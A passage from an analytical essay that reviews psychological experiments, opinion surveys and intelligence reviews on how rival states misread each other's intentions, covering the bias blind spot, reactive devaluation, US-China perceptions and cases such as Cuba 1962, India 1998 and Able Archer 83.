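In the part of the study on abortion, the researchers asked 66 students who called themselves strongly pro-choice and 22 who called themselves strongly pro-life what would happen if American courts restricted abortion. The students also guessed how classmates on each side would answer. Every pro-choice student expected more women to die from illegal abortions. They guessed that 25 percent of the pro-life students would expect this too, but 82 percent did. Even the pro-life students guessed that only 41 percent of their own side would. Pro-life students were much more likely to believe that most unwanted babies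 would be adopted (57 percent against 12), and both sides slightly underestimated this gap.

The other part concerned the death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man who was hit by a passing car in 1986 as he fled a group of white men in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. Stanford students read a summary of the case and judged whether a dozen statements about it were true. The researchers turned the answers into a score from 0, for the interpretation least favourable to Griffith, to 100, for the one least favourable to his pursuers. The 23 liberals averaged 63 and the 20 conservatives 54, a gap of 9 points. Liberals had expected a gap of 37 points and conservatives 36. Both groups had expected the average conservative to score lower than any conservative actually did.

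Sixteen politically neutral students did no better, and expected a gap of 41 points. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the mistake comes from an exaggerated idea of what partisanship does to people, which neutral observers share. Participants thought ideology had influenced other people's judgements more than their own, even when those people were on their own side. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?* describes a related experiment in which students read questionnaires their peers had filled in. The students credited like-minded peers with good reasons and attributed the others' views to error.

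The samples were small, and Stanford students may be more moderate than partisans elsewhere. Some students may also have described the most typical conservative they could imagine, when the researchers wanted the average one. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) pursued the same idea in the debate over affirmative action, suspecting that adversaries agreed more than they realised.

These results fit the last step of the four-step reasoning better than the second. A state that assumes its rival knows it means no harm underestimates how much the two disagree, and Robinson and colleagues found few mistakes of that kind. Their participants knew that the other side saw things differently and blamed ideology for the difference. Leaders in a long rivalry may likewise expect the rival to say that it feels threatened, and dismiss the complaint as propaganda before they hear it. Leaders seem more likely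 to assume that a rival knows they mean no harm when an issue is new, or when they have never heard the rival's view of it.

### The bias blind spot

People who attribute disagreement to bias tend not to suspect themselves of it. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross demonstrated the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see oneself as less susceptible to bias than other people. In one of their studies, participants read descriptions of eight biases, including self-interest and the habit of rating an opponent's proposals too low, and judged how much they and the average American showed each one. They rated themselves as less biased, but they did not rate themselves as less prone to three ordinary failings: procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take.

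Pronin and her co-authors attributed the difference to introspection. People can notice themselves procrastinating, but biases mostly work outside awareness. People who look for bias in their own thoughts therefore find only sincere reasons and conclude that they are unbiased. They can't observe other people's thoughts, so they judge others by their actions. Butterfield's frightened parties are in much the same position, because each knows its own intentions but sees only what the other does.

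The original samples were small, averaging 55 people per study. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated two of the studies in preregistered experiments with 969 participants, most of them American online workers and the rest students in Hong Kong. The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A positive number means participants rated themselves more favourably than they rated others. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

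| | 2002 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biases | 0.86 (0.43 to 1.28) | 1.00 (0.67 to 1.33) |
| Ordinary failings | −0.28 (−0.65 to 0.10) | 0.34 (0.23 to 0.46) |

The blind spot for bias held up well. In the largest sample, 621 Americans rated their own susceptibility to bias at an average of 4.7 on a nine-point scale and other people's at 6.5. The original study had found no such difference for ordinary failings, but participants in the larger samples also thought they procrastinated less than others. Chandrashekar and colleagues suspect that the original study was too small to detect this. The difference was still larger for biases than for failings, as the introspection account predicts, but some of the blind spot may come from people's general tendency to think well of themselves.

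Telling people about a bias did little to make them see it in themselves. The researchers asked participants to compare their characters with their peers', and most rated themselves above average. The researchers then explained that people commonly overrate themselves, and asked how objective measures would compare with the ratings. Only 18 percent of the 621 Americans conceded that objective measures would rate them lower than they had rated themselves. The Hong Kong students showed the blind spot too, although they were taking a course in social psychology and knew about biases in judgement. An official who has read Jervis may therefore still think the lesson applies mainly to the other side.

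In 2008 Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin reported experiments on how people treat opponents they consider biased. Participants saw those who disagreed with them as biased, which helped explain why they favoured conflict over cooperation. Participants whom the experimenters led to see an adversary as biased responded more aggressively, and responding this way made people look more biased and less deserving of cooperation themselves. Kennedy and Pronin called this a bias-perception conflict spiral. It resembles the spiral model, except that each side reacts to the other's apparent unreasonableness rather than to its weapons. The aggressive response is reasonable if the perception is correct, since arguing with someone who will not listen to evidence wastes time.

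### Love, hate and twelve dollars

An opponent can be biased without meaning any harm. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked more directly about malice. In their first study, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated how much one of the parties was motivated, in conflicts with the other, by love of its own members and by hatred of the other side, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who rated their own party gave love an average of 4.5 and hatred 3.6. Those who rated the opposing party gave love 3.5 and hatred 4.6.

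The researchers then put similar questions to 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians, in samples meant to represent each population. They asked why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. Respondents rated whether these supporters were motivated by love of their own side and by hatred of the other, each on a scale from 1 (certainly no) to 4 (certainly yes).

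| Whose motives | Who rated them | Love | Hate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israelis' | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis' | Palestinians | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians' | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians' | Israelis | 2.23 | 3.27 |

Israelis and Palestinians each thought the other group acted more from hate than from love. Israelis rated their own motives much more favorably than Palestinians' motives, while Palestinians rated their own love and hate almost equally. Waytz and colleagues suggest that weaker groups may find it more acceptable to express anger at a situation they want to change.

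In another sample, 498 Israelis answered questions about a peace settlement. Those who saw more hate and less love behind Palestinian violence were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and more inclined to think that Palestinians could never change (0.27). Both correlations are fairly weak, and they don't show which belief came first. Someone who has already given up on negotiation may find it easier to believe that the other side is full of hate.

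The last study was an experiment with 331 Americans, who rated their own party's motives and then the opposing party's. The researchers told all of them that their answers would be compared with those of the opposing party, and also told half that they could earn $12 by judging that party's motives accurately.

| Ratings of the opposing party, from 1 to 7 | Love | Hate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No payment for accuracy | 3.89 | 5.27 |
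| $12 for accuracy | 4.70 | 4.35 |

The offer of a bonus, which Waytz and colleagues eventually paid to one person, reversed the usual pattern, so participants evidently could give a kinder account of their opponents when they had a reason to. MPR News' *Want to solve the world's most heated disagreements?* (2014) reports that the researchers had first asked Republicans and Democrats to imagine themselves in the other side's position, which Ginges said had no effect.

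It is less clear whether the money changed what people believed. If accuracy meant matching the other party's description of itself, participants could earn the bonus by guessing that its members would speak well of themselves. The paid estimates were close to participants' ratings of their own parties, which were 4.66 for love and 4.09 for hate. But paid participants were also a little more optimistic about political agreement and less inclined to think that their opponents could never change, which suggests that some of them took the kinder account seriously. They were not significantly more willing to negotiate.

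A rival that loves its own group can still be dangerous. Soldiers who love their country can invade another one. Someone who correctly recognises love behind a rival's violence knows that the rival is not simply malicious, but not whether the rival would stop if it felt secure.

### The same proposal from Reagan and Gorbachev

Beliefs about an opponent's motives also affect how people judge his offers. Ross (1995) discusses reactive devaluation, which Kahneman and Renshon listed among their hawkish biases, in the chapter *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*.

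In the best-known study, Constance Stillinger and colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. They always described the same plan but attributed it to different people. The percentages are the shares of pedestrians who thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both countries evenly.

| Supposed author of the plan | Share who approved in this sense |
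| --- | --- |
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Compared with the analysts, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36. So most of the difference came from distrust of the rival rather than trust in the president.

Some of that distrust was sensible. A pedestrian can't work out in a minute whether a nuclear disarmament plan is balanced, so it helps to know who wrote it. The Soviet government was unlikely to propose cuts that left it worse off. Pedestrians would be biased if they gave this clue too much weight, but the survey doesn't show how much weight it deserved.

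In a later experiment, Israelis evaluated a peace proposal that their own government had made. They rated it lower when the experimenters attributed it to the Palestinians. Hawkish Israelis also thought a proposal was relatively bad for Israel when they believed it came from a dovish Israeli government, so a leader can meet the same distrust from opponents at home. In both countries, people drew conclusions from a label, which was false in the Israeli case. This shows that distrust can lead people to reject terms they would otherwise accept, but not that they were foolish to believe the experimenters.

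Reactive devaluation can also occur when people know all along who will make the offer. Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its investments in apartheid South Africa rated possible plans before and after the university announced its plan. They rated that plan lower after the announcement. This case is closer to a negotiation between unequal parties, because the university controlled the investments and the students could only press it to act. Once the university had chosen a plan, the students could infer that it was one the university could easily accept.

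The stronger party is especially likely to misjudge the reception of a generous offer. It can often get its way without offering anything, so the weaker side has reason to ask what the offer is for. The larger the concession, the more the weaker side may suspect a hidden cost. The stronger party, meanwhile, sees the concession as plain evidence of goodwill. If it tests the terms on its own public, it may hear something like Reagan's 90 percent and expect a similar response abroad. A refusal will then look like greed or hostility, when the weaker side may simply have judged the terms by who proposed them. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage and offered to share the benefits would have this problem in an extreme form. (Stillinger's survey measured only how Americans judged a Soviet offer, so the size of the effect in the other direction is a guess.)

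### When the other side really is worse

Most of these experiments measure a difference between how people judge themselves and how they judge others, which need not be a mistake. If one rival fights out of hatred and the other only to protect its people, the second would be correct in crediting itself with love and its enemy with hate, as Waytz's participants did. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge this, defining bias as a tendency to respond in a certain way rather than as error.

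To show that people misjudge themselves or their opponents, researchers need something to compare the judgements with. Robinson had the opponents' actual answers, so he could show that people had guessed wrong. Evidence for the bias blind spot rests partly on arithmetic, because most groups of people cannot be much less biased than people in general. But some members of a group are less biased than average, and the data don't identify them. A government that thinks itself more reasonable than its rival may be one of the less biased.

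Judgments of motives can best be checked against what each side says about itself, but this is a poor standard because people may hide their hatred or not recognise it. Israelis rated Palestinian hate at 3.27, and Palestinians rated their own at 3.29. By the Palestinians' own account, the Israelis were right about the hatred but underestimated the love, which they rated at 2.23 and Palestinians rated at 3.34. The Palestinians' mistake about Israelis, by the same test, was mostly to see more hate than Israelis admitted to. A government could make the Israelis' kind of mistake about a state that is both greedy and insecure, a type Glaser describes. It would have good evidence of the greed but could still overlook the fear.

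A government can be right about its own motives and its rival's and still be wrong about what the rival believes. The four-step reasoning depends on what the government thinks its rival believes, which Waytz and colleagues did not ask about. They asked Israelis why Palestinians fired rockets, but not what Palestinians thought Israel's reasons for bombing were. An Israeli who was certain that Israel acted out of love might have expected Palestinians to know this, or might have known that they saw only hate.

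## Surveys of how rival nations read each other's intentions

Bronfenbrenner's 1961 report, which gave the mirror image its name, drew on informal conversations, with no sample or questionnaire. Bronfenbrenner, an American social psychologist who spoke conversational Russian, talked with people he met on a visit to the Soviet Union. They told him that the Americans were the aggressors and that nobody could trust the American government, which was roughly what Americans said about the Soviet Union. He wrote, in a sentence quoted by Abbe, that "the Russian's distorted picture of us was curiously similar to our view of them". He warned that such pictures could become self-fulfilling, because each side read hostility into whatever the other did and overlooked their shared interests.

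Soviet citizens may have repeated the official line to Bronfenbrenner, a visiting American, and he had no way of knowing how many of them believed it. Two countries' views of each other can also match without being equally wrong. For example, each may call the other the aggressor when only one is planning a war.

Abbe sees the same symmetry between the United States and China today, with each describing the other's actions as expansionist, escalatory, revisionist and exploitative. She calls this mirror imaging, but it is the pattern Bronfenbrenner called the mirror image. By her account, however, Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though American views may be moving towards the same level of hostility.

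Polls show that many people in rival nations think highly of their own country. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 69 percent of Chinese, surveyed in spring 2025, and 53 percent of Americans think their country's unique characteristics make it the greatest in the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) studied opinion in both countries and found large gaps in how Americans and Chinese perceived each side's basic traits. It also found that individuals who thought their own nation exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other. Two populations can therefore, on average, admire themselves and think badly of each other even if many citizens hold only one of those views.

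### Plous and the perceptual dilemma

In surveys published from 1985 on, the psychologist Scott Plous asked American politicians to rank the possible outcomes of the nuclear arms race, first by their own preference and then as they thought the Soviet Union would. The politicians most wanted both sides to reduce their weapons, and least wanted the United States to disarm while the Soviet Union armed. They thought the Soviet Union most wanted to arm while the United States disarmed.

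Theorists had usually described the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other side does. Two governments in this game will arm even if they understand each other perfectly. Plous argued that the superpowers were in a *perceptual dilemma*, in which both sides would rather disarm together but each believes the other is seeking an advantage. In the game set out earlier, a defensive state holds back only if it sees at least a 2/3 chance that its rival will do the same. A government that thinks its rival most wants to arm alone will put that chance near zero and arm. If Plous was right, accurate information about what the other side wanted could have ended the race.

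American answers can't establish what Soviet leaders wanted, and the argument holds only if they too preferred mutual cuts. Politicians may also give a more peaceful ranking in a survey than they would follow in office. Jervis had raised a similar objection to the spiral theorists of the 1960s.

Plous's finding differs from the assumption that one's benevolence is obvious. A senator who believes that Moscow wants to arm while America doesn't can explain Soviet missiles without believing that Moscow knows America is harmless. He may be wrong about what Moscow wants rather than what it knows. The two mistakes may reinforce each other, because a senator who thinks Moscow feels safe will find it harder to explain the missiles by anything other than a desire to arm alone.

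Daniel Ames, Elke Weber and Xi Zou took up Plous's question in *Mind-reading in Strategic Interaction* (2012), this time with Americans judging Chinese attitudes to military escalation. They examined when people project their own preferences onto a rival and when they rely on a stereotype of the rival's group. Americans who thought the Chinese were much like themselves tended to assume that the Chinese shared their preferences, while those who saw little resemblance relied more on their stereotype of the Chinese.

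This makes mirror imaging less likely in the bitterest rivalries, where each side regards the other as alien. A leader who thinks of the enemy as a different kind of person will not assume that the enemy shares his horror of war. But he may still assume, through the illusion of transparency, that the enemy can see how he feels. Ames and his co-authors studied what people thought a rival wanted, so their results don't show whether perceived similarity affects this second assumption.

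### Americans and Chinese on each other's motives

The most direct survey evidence on the security dilemma comes from *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024), which reports a survey experiment in China and the United States. The researchers found evidence in both countries that each side acts for defensive reasons and fails to realise how the other perceives it. This pattern was especially pronounced among the Chinese.

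The cross-cultural research that Abbe reviews would lead one to expect the opposite. If Americans are more prone to projection, they should have been the worse offenders. One possible explanation is that the ability to see another person's point of view does little to reduce suspicion of a rival. A Chinese respondent might easily imagine what Americans are thinking, but imagine it as hostile.

The experiment's second finding fits this explanation. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek prompted some participants to consider the situation from the other country's perspective, a kind of exercise many scholars had recommended as a remedy for the security dilemma. It changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, describes the effect as depending on what participants already believed about the adversary, with some becoming more conciliatory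 and others less. Imagining a rival's position will give people reasons to reassure it if they think it is frightened, but more reason to resist it if they think it is predatory.

*Patriotism or Pressure? (2025)*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reanalyses survey and experimental data from the two countries. It finds that perspective taking lowers support for escalation, but that changes in how people see the security dilemma explain only a limited part of this effect. Nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, most strongly among people who attributed hostile motives to the other side.

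Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars believe can ease the security dilemma: whether offensive weapons can be told from defensive ones, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side fears the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The last prompt matters most here because it comes close to telling people what Butterfield thought they could never keep in mind. However, a few sentences in a questionnaire are a weak treatment compared with the years of news about the rivalry that respondents in both countries had already seen.

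People can distrust a rival country without considering it an enemy. In surveys of American and Chinese elites and the public in both countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2013), trust between the two countries was low, but only small minorities in either called the other an enemy. Most elites in both countries, most of the American public and the largest group of the Chinese public chose "competitor". Respondents who see a competitor may still be open to the idea that it arms out of caution, while those who see an enemy have mostly ruled that out. These answers are more than a decade old, and both governments have since become more openly adversarial.

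In the Chicago Council's surveys, two thirds of Americans said they preferred shared global leadership. Among Chinese respondents, 48 percent preferred it too, but 41 percent wanted China to be dominant. An American who charitably assumed that the Chinese shared the majority American view would be wrong about that 41 percent. A Chinese respondent who took American talk of leadership to mean domination would be wrong about most Americans, at least as they described themselves. These figures measure public opinion and are weak evidence of what either government intends.

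### A game of first strikes

Survey respondents have no money at stake, so they can be as suspicious or as generous as they like. In *War or Peace? (2017)*, 320 students in the United States, China and Japan had a reason to take the question more seriously because they played a game for money. Each played against an American, a Chinese and a Japanese partner in turn, knowing only the partner's nationality.

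An American player had thirty seconds to click a red button or leave it alone. If neither player clicked, each received $14. If anyone clicked, the first to do so received $12 and the other received nothing, with no chance to retaliate. Chinese and Japanese students played for similar stakes in their own currencies. Clicking first therefore earned a player less than mutual restraint, but it protected against ending up with nothing.

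A simple calculation shows how little suspicion it takes to justify a strike. Let *q* be the probability that the partner clicks, and suppose that if both click, each is equally likely to be first. Then:

- leaving the button alone is worth 14 × (1 − *q*)
- clicking is worth 12 × (1 − *q*) + 6 × *q* = 12 − 6*q*

Someone who cares only about the money should strike if he thinks *q*, the chance that the other player will strike, is above 1/4.

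The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. Those who already thought of relations between the two countries as competitive attacked more often. To find out why people attacked, the researchers then let anyone who had clicked red switch to a blue button, which cost both players $2 and left each with $12. A frightened player would lose nothing by switching, while one who wanted to hurt the partner would stay with red. From the responses to this offer and to other questions, the researchers concluded that the attacks were mainly defensive.

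In a second study, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews with experts on the economic relationship between the United States and China. Those who saw a positive account struck Chinese partners less often, and those who saw a negative one became angrier about China's rise and struck more often. The positive account did not change how viewers treated Japanese partners, so it had not simply put them in a better mood.

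A victim of one of these strikes would have lost $14 because of a stranger who gained nothing by it, and could easily have taken the strike for malice. Players did not learn after each round what their partners had done, so the experiment does not show how victims would have explained a strike. It does show that people motivated mostly by fear can treat a rival exactly as an aggressor would. The players were psychology undergraduates risking small sums, whereas a government that strikes first has to expect retaliation.

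### Power and the sense of threat

Pomeroy (2025), in *The Damocles Delusion*, argues that feeling powerful makes leaders see more threats, whereas most theories of international politics assume that a stronger state feels safer. He draws on psychological research in which people with power relied more on gut feeling, stereotypes and prior beliefs, and showed less empathy. To explain part of this, the psychologist Susan Fiske suggested in 1993 that employees study their boss closely because the boss controls what happens to them, while the boss has less need to study the employees. Pomeroy argues that leaders of strong states also rely on their instincts, which tend to make foreign rivals seem threatening.

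He first tested the idea in July 2021 on 880 adults in Beijing, who imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. He told everyone there was a 10 percent chance the neighbour would eventually use nuclear weapons against them. Half learned that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and had a 90 percent chance of destroying its nuclear programme in an attack. The other half learned that the two countries were about equal and that an attack had a 10 percent chance of success. Participants leading the powerful country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a 0-to-10 scale. The effect was larger among people who already believed that other countries often harbour aggressive intentions towards China.

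In May 2024 he ran a longer version with 1,434 adults in the United States. This time the neighbour only might be developing nuclear weapons, and its motives were unclear. He also added a group in the role of leader of a much weaker country with a 5 percent chance of a successful attack. The table shows how much higher leaders of the much more powerful country scored than those of the much weaker one.

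| Question | Length of scale | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 7 points | 0.24 |
| Other countries nearby will follow with nuclear weapons | 7 points | 0.15 |
| Support for attacking the neighbour's nuclear sites | 10 points | 1.21 |
| Better to take risky military action now than face losses later | 7 points | 0.96 |
| The situation is urgent | 7 points | 0.37 |
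| Confidence in one's own assessment of the threat | 10 points | 0.45 |

Power changed what people wanted to do much more than it changed how hostile they thought the neighbour was. Pomeroy treats the last three answers as signs of intuitive thinking, and his statistical analysis attributes the whole effect of power on perceived hostility to them. But a leader could also deliberately prefer an early attack when the chance of success is 90 percent and reject one when it is 5 percent. The experiment changed the country's strength and its military options together, so it can't fully separate a feeling of power from a calculation about what would work. People who had decided to attack may also have described the neighbour as more hostile to justify attacking.

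Pomeroy also ran an experiment in which Americans who had to answer under time pressure were more likely to see China as a serious threat with aggressive intentions. This supports the link between haste and alarm, but not the link between power and haste.

To see whether people closer to government showed the same pattern, he reanalysed face-to-face interviews that other researchers had conducted in Moscow in 2020 with 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, military and security officers, legislators, journalists, academics and business people. Those who thought that Russia's influence and military strength had grown were more likely to see the United States as a threat to Russian security, to think NATO expansion dangerous and to call Ukraine hostile. This held after he allowed for military service, militant attitudes and membership of the ruling party. But the study was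 observational, so the link may have another cause. People who accepted the Kremlin's general view of the world would probably have said both that Russia was rising and that the West was dangerous, and party membership is only a rough measure of that acceptance.

The last body of evidence is 300 volumes of American government documents from 1945 to 1988, containing over 142 million words. Pomeroy used a computer model that places words close together if they often occur near the same other words. He combined words for strength, such as "stronger" and "capable", with "us", "we" and "our", and did the same with words for weakness. The words for American strength were closer to words for a Soviet, Chinese or Viet Cong threat than the words for American weakness were. At a March 1970 meeting, for instance, President Nixon called the United States the strongest nation in the world, while a defence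 official listed ways in which Soviet missiles could endanger its cities, airfields and bombers.

The model can't show whether talk of strength leads officials to perceive threats or perceived threats prompt the talk. Officials who are worried about an enemy have every reason to discuss what their own forces can do. Pomeroy also acknowledges that bureaucrats may exaggerate threats to attract money. Earlier experiments give his theory mixed support. In one, by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero, participants who learned that their side was stronger perceived less military threat.

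None of Pomeroy's studies measured how threatening powerful people thought they looked. His theory suggests that they may not think about it much, because leaders who pay less attention to others will also pay less attention to what others fear. This is compatible with the bargaining research described earlier, although that research seems to point the other way because weaker negotiators were more prone to the illusion of transparency. A weak negotiator may worry that a stronger one can tell what he is thinking, while a strong negotiator may not consider how he looks to the other side and so may never notice that he seems threatening.

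For a state with a large lead, growing stronger would be dangerous. Its rivals would have more reason to fear it, and its leaders would more readily see hostility in what those rivals did and find attacking them more attractive. Pomeroy applies this to current American policy, arguing that Americans would feel more threatened by China if they felt more powerful relative to it. He recommends that a strong country try to think like a weak one. The effects he measured on perceived hostility are small, about a quarter of a point on the scales he used, so they suggest a slight tendency that might add up over many decisions.

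### Publics and elites

Most of these studies questioned ordinary citizens rather than officials. There is only weak evidence that experienced officials would read rivals' intentions better. In a 2022 article, *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer combined the results of 162 paired experimental treatments given to both political elites and members of the public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. Much of the gap in their attitudes reflected the kinds of people who made up the elite rather than any special expertise.

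Officials also decide in groups, where colleagues might correct one another's mistakes. Kertzer and colleagues tested this in three large experiments and found groups just as susceptible as individuals to hawkish biases, including reactive devaluation and the tendency to see harm as intended. More diverse groups did no better. A later experiment examined costly signals, which are acts a state would be unlikely to take unless it meant them. Groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. The experiment concerned signals of firmness, but a committee that holds to its first impression would also be harder to reassure.

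Elites can be wrong even about people whose opinions they could easily look up. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 American foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the American public. The professionals consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mostly because they relied on stereotypes rather than projecting their own views. The study by Ames and colleagues would predict this of people who see themselves as unlike the average voter. If professionals misjudge their fellow citizens after decades of published polls, they are unlikely to judge reliably what a closed foreign leadership thinks of them.

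These comparisons concern how people respond to a scenario or question, and they don't show that leaders and citizens start with the same beliefs. A foreign minister has read intercepted messages and met his counterpart, and his staff may include a specialist in how the rival government reacts. He may still interpret what he knows with the same biases as anyone else.

### What a survey can show

Suppose the United States sends more patrols through the South China Sea. A pollster could ask American and Chinese respondents why it did so, and ask the Americans how they expect the Chinese to answer. The respondents' own explanations would show whether the two publics disagree about American motives. To test whether Americans assume that their benevolence is obvious, the pollster would also need to compare the Americans' predictions with the actual Chinese answers.

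Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of Americans and 20 percent of Chinese call the patrols defensive. If Americans guess that 25 percent of Chinese call them defensive, they have a good idea of how their country looks. If they guess 65 percent, they overestimate the share by 45 points and will be puzzled when China responds with patrols of its own. The gap between American and Chinese views of the patrols is 60 points either way, so a survey that measured only that gap would not distinguish the two cases.

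Kertzer, Brutger and Quek came closest to this design because they examined both sides of the same rivalry. Plous, Ames and Pomeroy mostly asked what people thought a rival wanted or how dangerous it was. Their results are good evidence for the last of the four steps, in which a state concludes that its rival is hostile, but only indirect evidence that the state believes its rival knows it has nothing to fear.

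The wording of the third question would also matter. An American might correctly predict that Chinese respondents will call the patrols aggressive, but mistakenly think that they, or at least their leaders, know the patrols are not. The pollster would therefore have to ask Americans both what the Chinese will say and what they believe. Landau-Wells found that even without any rivalry, Americans who did not share a fear of climate change or illegal immigration could not guess better than chance why others felt it, so people who think their own country harmless may struggle to answer accurately.

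A survey of the Chinese public measures what citizens are willing to tell a pollster, but American policymakers have to anticipate what a handful of Chinese leaders believe, and nobody can expect those leaders to answer a questionnaire candidly. American officials have often written down what they thought a rival government believed about the United States, in intelligence estimates, minutes and memoirs. Historians can compare some of those judgements with the rival's own records, which became available later.

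## Intelligence reviews that found mirror imaging

Intelligence analysts write down their judgements of a rival before anyone knows the outcome. When an important judgement proves wrong, the government often orders a review, and American reviewers have more than once blamed mirror imaging.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, gave the standard account of mirror imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the agency published for its own analysts. He thought analysts resort to it when they run out of evidence. An analyst who doesn't know how the Indian cabinet thinks asks what he would do in its place and assumes the cabinet will do the same. Heuer accepted that analysts may have nothing better to go on, but thought such guesses deserved little confidence. In 1977, for example, American analysts saw what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many of them, especially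 those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence, reasoning that South Africa had no enemy it could usefully drop a bomb on.

Mirror imaging in this sense covers much more than assuming that one's benevolence is obvious. The analysts of 1977 misjudged what South Africa wanted, but their reasoning did not depend on what South Africa thought of the United States. The same is largely true of two better-known failures, over Cuba and India.

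### Cuba in 1962 and India in 1998

In a special estimate on 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to install missiles in Cuba that could strike the United States. According to the text reproduced by Alpha History, they thought the Soviet weapons arriving there were meant to protect Fidel Castro's government against what the Cubans and Soviets "conceive to be a danger" of American attack. They added that the Soviets evidently recognised the risks of building an offensive base. Less than a month later, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

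These analysts gave Moscow's fear of an American attack as the main reason for the shipments, so they did not assume that Moscow saw America as harmless. Their mistake was to expect Soviet leaders to judge the risks as the analysts themselves did.

Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He argued that no method of estimating can tell analysts when an enemy is about to make a dramatic mistake. In his view, Khrushchev had misjudged how the United States would react, so in a sense the analysts understood his position better than he did. Khrushchev did have to withdraw the missiles, which gives Kent's argument some support. But Kent judged the mistake by an American view of Soviet interests, and Khrushchev may have thought the gamble was worth its risks.

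Michael Douglas Smith re-examined this defence in *The Perils of Analysis* (2007), published in the CIA's journal. Kent had himself described many of the pitfalls of analysis, and Smith concluded from the case that awareness of mental traps "is not enough". The experiments on the bias blind spot also suggest this.

India began a series of nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 without any warning from American intelligence. CIA director George Tenet asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why. In a press statement on 2 June, Tenet admitted, "We did not get it right." Jeremiah told reporters that analysts had expected everyone else to behave as Americans would, and could not see why India would sacrifice economic advantages to test. He called this the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set", a phrase Heuer quotes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*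 points out that Indian voters had just elected a government committed to "inducting" nuclear weapons. Tenet wrote in his memoirs, quoted in DNA's *CIA failed to detect Indian nuke tests in 1998*, that the agency had not sufficiently expected Indian politicians to do what they had openly promised.

India also worked hard to hide the preparations, which may explain the failure without mirror imaging. Clark (2021) describes crews who worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking spots by dawn. They covered the shafts with camouflage netting and used radio code names for them, such as "White House" and "Taj Mahal". Scientists travelled under false names, pretending to attend conferences. Tenet thought an earlier American protest had shown the Indians what to conceal. Both explanations may be right, since analysts who considered a test implausible would have had less reason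 to look for a hidden one.

### Able Archer 83 and RYaN

The Soviet war scare of 1983 is more relevant to the assumption that one's own benevolence is obvious, because American analysts had to judge what Soviet leaders believed about American intentions. Relations were at their worst in years. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe.

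Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The historian Simon Miles gives the 1983 script in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany with the help of chemical weapons. NATO replied with nuclear strikes on East European cities and, when these failed to stop the advance, with an all-out attack. The staff played this out from 7 to 11 November. (A British summary dated the exercise from 2 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites an American after-action report against that date.)

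The exercise concluded a much larger series called Autumn Forge, in which real troops moved. Researchers at the National Security Archive, a private institute that collects declassified documents, report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) that the series included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers in 170 flights. During Able Archer itself, some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. NATO had also changed its procedures that year. According to the British summary, published by the National Security Archive (2025), earlier exercises had begun with NATO forces already at general alert. In 1983, the messages took them from normal readiness to general alert step by step, as they would before a real war.

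Soviet intelligence was developing a programme called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a surprise attack. The planned indicators included unusually full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, the evacuation of museum collections, the mass slaughter of livestock and large transfers of money to Swiss banks. These observations would feed a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength using 40,000 weighted factors. In February 1983 the KGB cabled its stations abroad that the work was now "of particularly grave importance", according to a declassified CIA article.

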